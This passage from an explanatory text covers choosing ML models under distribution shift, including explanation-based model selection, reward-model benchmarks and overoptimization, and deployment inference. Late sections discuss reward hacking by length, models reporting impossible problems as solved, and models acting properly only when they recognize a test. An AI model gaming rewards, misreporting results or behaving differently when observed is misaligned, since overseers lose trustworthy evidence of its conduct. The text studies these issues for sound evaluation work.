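| Trained on the cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In-domain validation picked the first classifier, with a regret of 11.7 points. Explanations of its predictions gave high weight to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

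The researchers then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit people who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. These users saw a few messages with each classifier's most important words side by side, and chose the classifier they expected to do best in the real world. Singh reports in *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* that with LIME, 89% of users identified the better classifier.

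Random messages gave worse results than a set picked to cover the model's behaviour. To pick such a set, Ribeiro and colleagues define a word's importance as the square root of its total weight over all explanations. The set's score is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its messages' explanations, so a second message whose explanation has the same words adds nothing. Adding the message that raises the score most at each step guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score.

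With 100 users in each setting, the 89% is clearly better than guessing. But all the users judged the same pair of classifiers, one of which the researchers had cleaned, so the study tested only one selection decision. It also had no group that read the messages without highlighted words. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which people looked at many mistakes on the same dataset and still missed its problems, which suggests the highlighting helped.

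A simulated test resembles underspecification more closely. The researchers added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, while in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests until two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated user marked every artificial word that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on them. The user picked the better forest more often with LIME explanations of representative reviews than with the other methods. However, the simulated user recognized every artificial word, and real users may not.

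In a third experiment, 27 graduate students judged a classifier that the researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students answered the same questions twice, and being asked again may itself have made some of them more suspicious.

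### A less encouraging study with images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to choose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had been trained on correct labels. The other's positive training examples were all cars, vans and trucks, so it worked as a car detector.

Participants first studied 32 example images with each network's prediction and confidence. They then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right about a particular image, and three about which one to deploy. Some participants saw saliency maps only with the examples, some saw them with the questions as well, and some saw none. The maps came from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM (another common saliency method), or an artificial "oracle" whose highlighting followed simple rules and always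 indicated the right answer.

| Map | Accuracy, maps with examples only | Accuracy, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

No difference from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was a drop from 67.8% without maps to 48.9% with SmoothGrad (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). Of the participants who saw oracle maps, 41.7% described the car detector's mistakes correctly, compared with 16.7% of those without maps, but their choices did not clearly improve. The maps also made no significant difference on a second task, predicting whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

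The study was too small to show that maps are useless. It divided 42 participants among seven groups of about six people. Even if all 90 answers from a group of six were independent, the study could have reliably detected only an improvement of about 20 points or more. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the improvement would have had to be even larger. Im and colleagues say that they could not have detected very small gains.

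The task also differed from the LIME newsgroup study in ways that made maps less useful. Participants without maps could learn a lot from the labelled examples, and some worked out each network's error rates. A car detector and a bus detector may also both highlight the vehicle, just as the colour and shape models both highlight the digit. In the newsgroup study, the bad features were words that anyone could recognize as irrelevant.

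### Features that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the user does not know about. One task was to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class, and trained networks that relied on this signal. They repeated this with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and compared the networks with ones that did not rely on a spurious signal.

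The first measure compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps of defective networks, which relied on the tag, scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog photographs, the plain gradient gave the sound network a higher score than the defective one, 0.76 against 0.71, so a selector who rejected the higher-scoring network would have rejected the sound one. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed reliance on blur.

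TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between a network that relied on a spurious feature and one that did not. TCAV therefore offers little protection against spurious features that nobody thinks to test for.

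The researchers also tried influence functions, which rank training images by how much each affects the model's loss on a given test image. If the test image has a tag and the network relies on tags, more of the top-ranked training images have tags too. The user again has to pick a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked training images have in common.

In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and some had been told about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

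| Shown to participants | Not told: sound model | Not told: defective model | Told: sound model | Told: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been told what to look for and had TCAV scores rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the signal is unknown. The result is slightly better for model selection, which only requires ranking the candidates. Uninformed participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the defective one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. However, medians do not show how many participants would have ranked the two models correctly.

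*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that compares different kinds of explanation on the same scale.

### Saliency that matches expert judgement

Instead of looking for a bad feature, a selector could prefer the model whose saliency maps best match the region an expert would examine. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured how well such a match predicts performance on shifted data. They compared the most highlighted pixels with a region marked as relevant and calculated

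overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

The first experiment used artificial images in which the number of crosses determined the class, but a box in one corner also revealed it. In the test data, the box changed corners. An ordinary network learned only the box and ranked every test image wrongly. Across all training methods and random seeds, networks with higher overlap did better on the test data.

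This link disappeared on two chest X-ray tasks. For pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients' training images were taken from one viewing direction, and the association between direction and disease was reversed in the test data. For enlarged hearts, the spurious feature was the hospital system that supplied the image. The researchers trained networks in six ways, using ten random seeds for each. The table gives averages for ordinary training and for three methods that discourage the network from using pixels outside the marked region. Performance is measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

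| Training method | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the region | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Penalize different internal responses to full and shuffled images | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Penalize gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

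Choosing the method with the most overlap would give an AUC of 0.49 for pneumonia, no better than guessing, when 0.68 was available. For enlarged hearts, the same choice would lower the AUC by only 0.04.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to one part of the image. A different viewing direction or scanner can alter the whole image, including the region the expert marked, so a network can rely on that region and still use the wrong evidence. They also caution that their samples were small and their shifts large. Overlap with the expert's marks is an unsafe selection rule because it was not linked to generalization on two tasks, but saliency maps can still indicate a problem. On the same X-rays, the ordinary network's average map showed more reliance on the patient's shoulders when the spurious correlation was present.

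### Explanations can change under shift

People usually inspect explanations on validation data, but an explanation that is accurate there may be less accurate on the target data. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) measured this on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. It scored Grad-CAM maps by fidelity, meaning how well the highlighted regions account for the model's prediction.

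| Training method | Fidelity, familiar cameras | Fidelity, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.612 | 0.520 |

GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst group. Even when a network identified the animal correctly, its map could also highlight tree branches.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that such scores often rise when a text model is given unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. One of their scores, comprehensiveness, measures how far the predicted class's probability falls when the highlighted words are hidden. The table shows comprehensiveness for a model trained on Yelp reviews, with words chosen either by an attribution method called DeepLift or at random.

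| Test data | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Hiding any words changes the model's predictions more on unfamiliar data, which raises the scores of DeepLift's explanations and of random words by the same amount. DeepLift's higher score therefore doesn't show that its explanations are better, and Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method only if it beats a random baseline. One method, which multiplies the network's attention weights by their gradients, beat the baseline in every test, while several others sometimes did no better than random words.

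The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' fidelity scores, which they report without a random baseline. Part of the drop in these scores on new cameras could come from changes in how the network responds to any missing region.

Li and colleagues also used explanations to improve training. They blended pairs of images of the same class from different domains and penalized the network when its explanation map for the blended image differed from a blend of the maps for the two original images. Average accuracy on new cameras rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. Requiring stable maps would not help with the digits, because the colour model's maps highlight the strokes in every domain.

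### Who decides which features are legitimate?

No explanation method can determine whether a model should use a feature. Adebayo and colleagues write that this ultimately takes domain expertise. In their X-ray example the decision is easy, because a hospital tag has no clinical connection with a child's age. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the decision was also easy for non-experts, who marked words for removal from the newsgroup classifier. Of about 200 words marked on average, 174 were chosen by at least half of the users. Retraining without the marked words raised accuracy on the religion web pages.

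In other cases, common sense isn't enough to judge whether a model should use a feature. A patient's age may be a sound medical predictor or a stand-in for which hospital treated the patient. An expert may also reject a reliable pattern because it is unfamiliar. For the digits, judging the features requires knowing whether the classifier is meant to recognize digits or colours.

Rejecting every model that uses a suspect feature can also be too strict, because a small weight on a spurious feature can improve performance on the target distribution, as in Teney and colleagues' linear example. A more useful test measures how much accuracy a candidate loses when the feature changes by a plausible amount. Editing the feature in validation images can provide an estimate of this loss.

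Attempts to automate the check have mostly automated the search for suspicious features. One approach divides images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues expect it to find a hospital tag but miss a blurred background, because it can only find features that the segmentation picks out. AI models can also suggest features, but their descriptions of the OODSelect image subsets were inconsistent. A counterfactual edit is still needed to confirm that the model uses a proposed feature, and someone who knows the target must judge whether the feature's relation to the label will hold there.

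## Choosing language models and reward models

The classifiers described so far were trained on known data, so someone choosing among them could tell which inputs resembled that data. This is often impossible with general-purpose language models, because developers train them on vast collections of text and rarely disclose the full contents. A set of legal questions may be new to one model and almost identical to text in another's training data, so "in-distribution accuracy" no longer means the same thing for every model.

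Some benchmark questions may also have appeared in training. Suppose model A was trained on a fifth of a benchmark's questions, answers all of those correctly and gets 70% of the rest right, for a score of 76%. Model B was trained on none of the questions and scores 74%. Someone choosing by benchmark score would pick A, although B is 4 points better on new questions.

Free-text answers add a third difficulty. Two correct answers may share almost no words, so measuring accuracy requires a grader, which is often another model that makes its own errors.

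### Agreement between fine-tuned copies

Foundation models, such as CLIP and GPT-2, are large models pretrained on broad data. Fine-tuning one gives "in-distribution" (ID) a clear meaning again, because the team knows which data it fine-tuned on. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether agreement between fine-tuned models can still be used to estimate the line relating ID to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

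The method works only if agreement falls on the target in step with accuracy. Copies of one pretrained model that have had only light fine-tuning may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data, and so keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. The researchers tried three ways of making the copies differ:

- starting the linear head, the final layer that turns the model's features into an answer, from different random weights;
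- presenting the training examples in a different order;
- training each copy on a different random 10% of the examples.

The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates as a percentage of the true value, so a 10% error on an accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points. The two question-answering targets use F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, instead of accuracy.

| Training data → target | Random heads | Example order | Data subsets |
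|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions on Wikipedia → on Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Wikipedia → on Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| MNLI → another inference dataset | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on target data as on familiar data. For networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, any of the three sources of variation was enough to make the lines match.

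The pool can also combine models from different families. After fine-tuning, GPT, OPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters lay on a single accuracy line for question answering and text classification, and their agreements lay on nearly the same line. On the Amazon and Reddit questions, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the models' true performance. Validation scores would probably have ranked this pool well too, since the models' accuracies lay on one rising line.

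The method did not work for checkpoints of OLMo, another language model, without fine-tuning, because their scores on the two datasets were only weakly related. It was also unreliable when the agreements did not fit a line closely, and average thresholded confidence usually gave better estimates then. When GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking a passage, all three sources of variation worked. But these were short answers to reading questions, and the fine-tuned language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to long answers from current models.

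### Reward models and the shift that training causes

A reward model gives a score to each answer that a language model writes. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, by fitting

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They can then use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher.

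Both uses shift the distribution of answers towards those whose quality the reward model overestimates. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above average, and the other half is error. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer's quality would be 1.77 above average. RLHF can cause a larger shift, since the trained policy can frequently write answers that the original policy would almost never have written.

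Answer length can be a spurious cue for a reward model, like colour in the digit example. If the longer answer is the better one in 85% of held-out pairs, a reward model that scores only length is 85% accurate. Training a language model against it produces longer and longer answers, whether or not they are better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by lengthening the answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

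### Why accuracy on preference pairs can mislead

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good answer and three worse ones. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models have already seen them.

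The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks when each reward model chose among 16 answers. The researchers then trained the same starting policy, a version of the language model Tulu 3, with 17 of the reward models, five of which are shown in the table. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

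| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, poor on the benchmark | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was the best for choosing among answers (zero regret). When used for RLHF, it barely improved the policy and had a regret of 6.2 points. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, but nine models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies within about a point of each other.

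Malik and colleagues found that RLHF worked less well when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts. They advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own training setup instead of using that model itself.

Several other studies compare reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 reward models that judge calls to software tools. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out reasons for their judgements. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models on prompts in several languages. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each.

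| Study | Benchmark measure | Use | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *ToolRM* | Tool-calling benchmark | Best of 32 | 0.84 on average |
| Shang and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | RLHF | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | General multilingual benchmark | RLHF | r² below 0.1 |
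| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Cultural benchmark | RLHF | r² above 0.6 |

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than RLHF results, probably because best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The last row shows that a benchmark closer to the intended use can also predict RLHF results. The weak correlations in *R-Align* may partly reflect a narrow range, since accuracy on one of its benchmarks varied only from 73% to 76%. On that benchmark, a score that also checks the reward model's reasons correlated at 0.95 with the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results.

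Shang and colleagues explain part of the mismatch by showing that some errors do no harm and others even help. In their simplified setting, training changes the log-weight of each possible answer, which determines its probability, at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and all the others have reward −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's log-weight grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's log-weight grows. This still counts as an error in ranking accuracy whenever the benchmark pairs the mediocre answer with a bad one.

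They therefore propose a measure that does not count a ranking error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them was also below 0.4. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement, so they are indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

### Ensembles of reward models

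Combining several reward models can stop a policy from exploiting the errors of just one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five scores for one answer are 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while another answer gets 0.4 from every copy. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.5 to 0.4, because of one high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second answer ahead, 0.4 to 0. The third rule with λ = 0.5 also ranks the second answer higher, 0.4 to 0.22.

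A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and in one version the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell under the mean as n grew, but not under the two cautious rules. In RLHF, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

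In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 models from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On one summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but they disagreed more as RLHF changed the policy. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

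Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But averaging could not remove errors that every member shared. Policies trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify this limit. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

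J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. In one of their audits, four evaluators were worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

They also prove that the evaluators' scores alone can't be used to detect a shared error. If every evaluator overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if such answers really were better. The error doesn't show up as disagreement either, because the evaluators agree. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as answers that someone has checked.

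In a test on school mathematics problems, five evaluators scored 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. Choosing by the mean of their scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The best single evaluator picked a correct answer for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. On average across the five evaluators, using the mean instead of a single evaluator's score gained 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

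*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training gains carry over to the true reward if the reward model is close enough to it on the starting policy's answers. It also derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges as members are added, though that average still contains any error the members share.

### Being right every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its score on a single try may not show how reliable it is. If one model always fails the same 3% of questions and another has an independent 3% chance of failing on any try, both score 97% on a single try. Over five tries, the first model gets 97% of questions right every time, while the second does so for only 86%.

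Consistency can separate models that otherwise tie, or even reverse their order. *EarthRecord* (2026) ran models three times on 226 questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. Its counts give these percentages:

| Model | Right on an average run | Right on all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% |
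| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 19.5% |

The first three models score nearly the same on an average run, but their scores differ by up to 9 points when all three runs must be right. GPT-6 Luna scores 9 points higher than Qwen 3.7 Flash on an average run but slightly lower when every run must be right. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The uncertainty ranges of GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

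The right measure depends on how the model will be used. Occasional failures may do little harm if software can check each answer and request another, but consistency matters more if nobody checks the answers.

### When a model recognizes a test

Some tests measure whether a model behaves properly, for example whether it follows the rules when breaking them would finish a task sooner. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, its test results come from a different distribution than its behaviour in use.

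Suppose model A acts improperly in 1% of cases when it recognizes a test and in 10% otherwise, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Model B acts improperly in 4% of cases whether or not it is being tested. A scores better on the test, but if nothing in actual use looks like a test, A acts improperly in 10% of cases there, compared with 4% for B.

During a test, some language models write that they suspect they are being tested. This does not prove that the model would behave differently in deployment, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

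Evaluators can edit the test cases, as with the recoloured digits, to remove details that make them look artificial, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also draw cases from real use. Some signs of a test may remain with either method.

### From a benchmark to a claim about deployment

Benchmark results usually support a decision only through several steps. A team may argue that a high-scoring model will write better drafts, that reviewers will catch most of the remaining mistakes, and that the final work will therefore be good. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines when such steps can be joined. Even if each step is projectible, meaning that evidence from observed cases justifies its particular claim about unobserved ones, the whole chain may not be.

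The result of one study can serve as the starting point of the next only if the two match in five respects, or if further evidence covers the difference:

- the object tested, such as a bare model or a complete application;
- the population of cases;
- the conditions, including prompts and tools;
- the outcome measured;
- the period, including the version of the system.

In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. These figures don't show that the reviewed memos are sound. If the application fails to find a controlling case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

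A chain can fail even when all five respects match. Its steps must also rest on compatible assumptions, and the argument must account for the uncertainty in each step and any dependence between steps, such as shared test questions. Suppose two systems have each written 100 memos, and reviewers catch 90% of all defects in the two systems' drafts.

| | Defects in drafts | Defects left, assuming 90% caught | Defects actually left |
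|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, higher benchmark score | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| System 2, lower benchmark score | 26 | 2.6 | 1 |

The reviewers caught 27 of the 30 defects overall, but only half of System 1's, which were mostly omitted cases and hard to spot. System 2's were mostly invented citations, which are easy to check. Combining the benchmark result with the average catch rate favors System 1, although System 2 leaves fewer defects after review. The calculation would be valid if reviewers were equally likely to catch a draft defect from either system.

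The RewardBench 2 results show a similar gap. A reward model that chose well among a fixed policy's answers did not necessarily train a good policy, because training changed both the answers and the outcome measured.

A law firm could test candidate systems directly by running each one on a sample of the firm's own requests, putting the drafts through its normal review and counting the defects in the final memos. It would not need to establish that any candidate is good at legal reasoning in general. The result would apply only to the kinds of request sampled and the versions tested, so a new model, database or review procedure would require another test.
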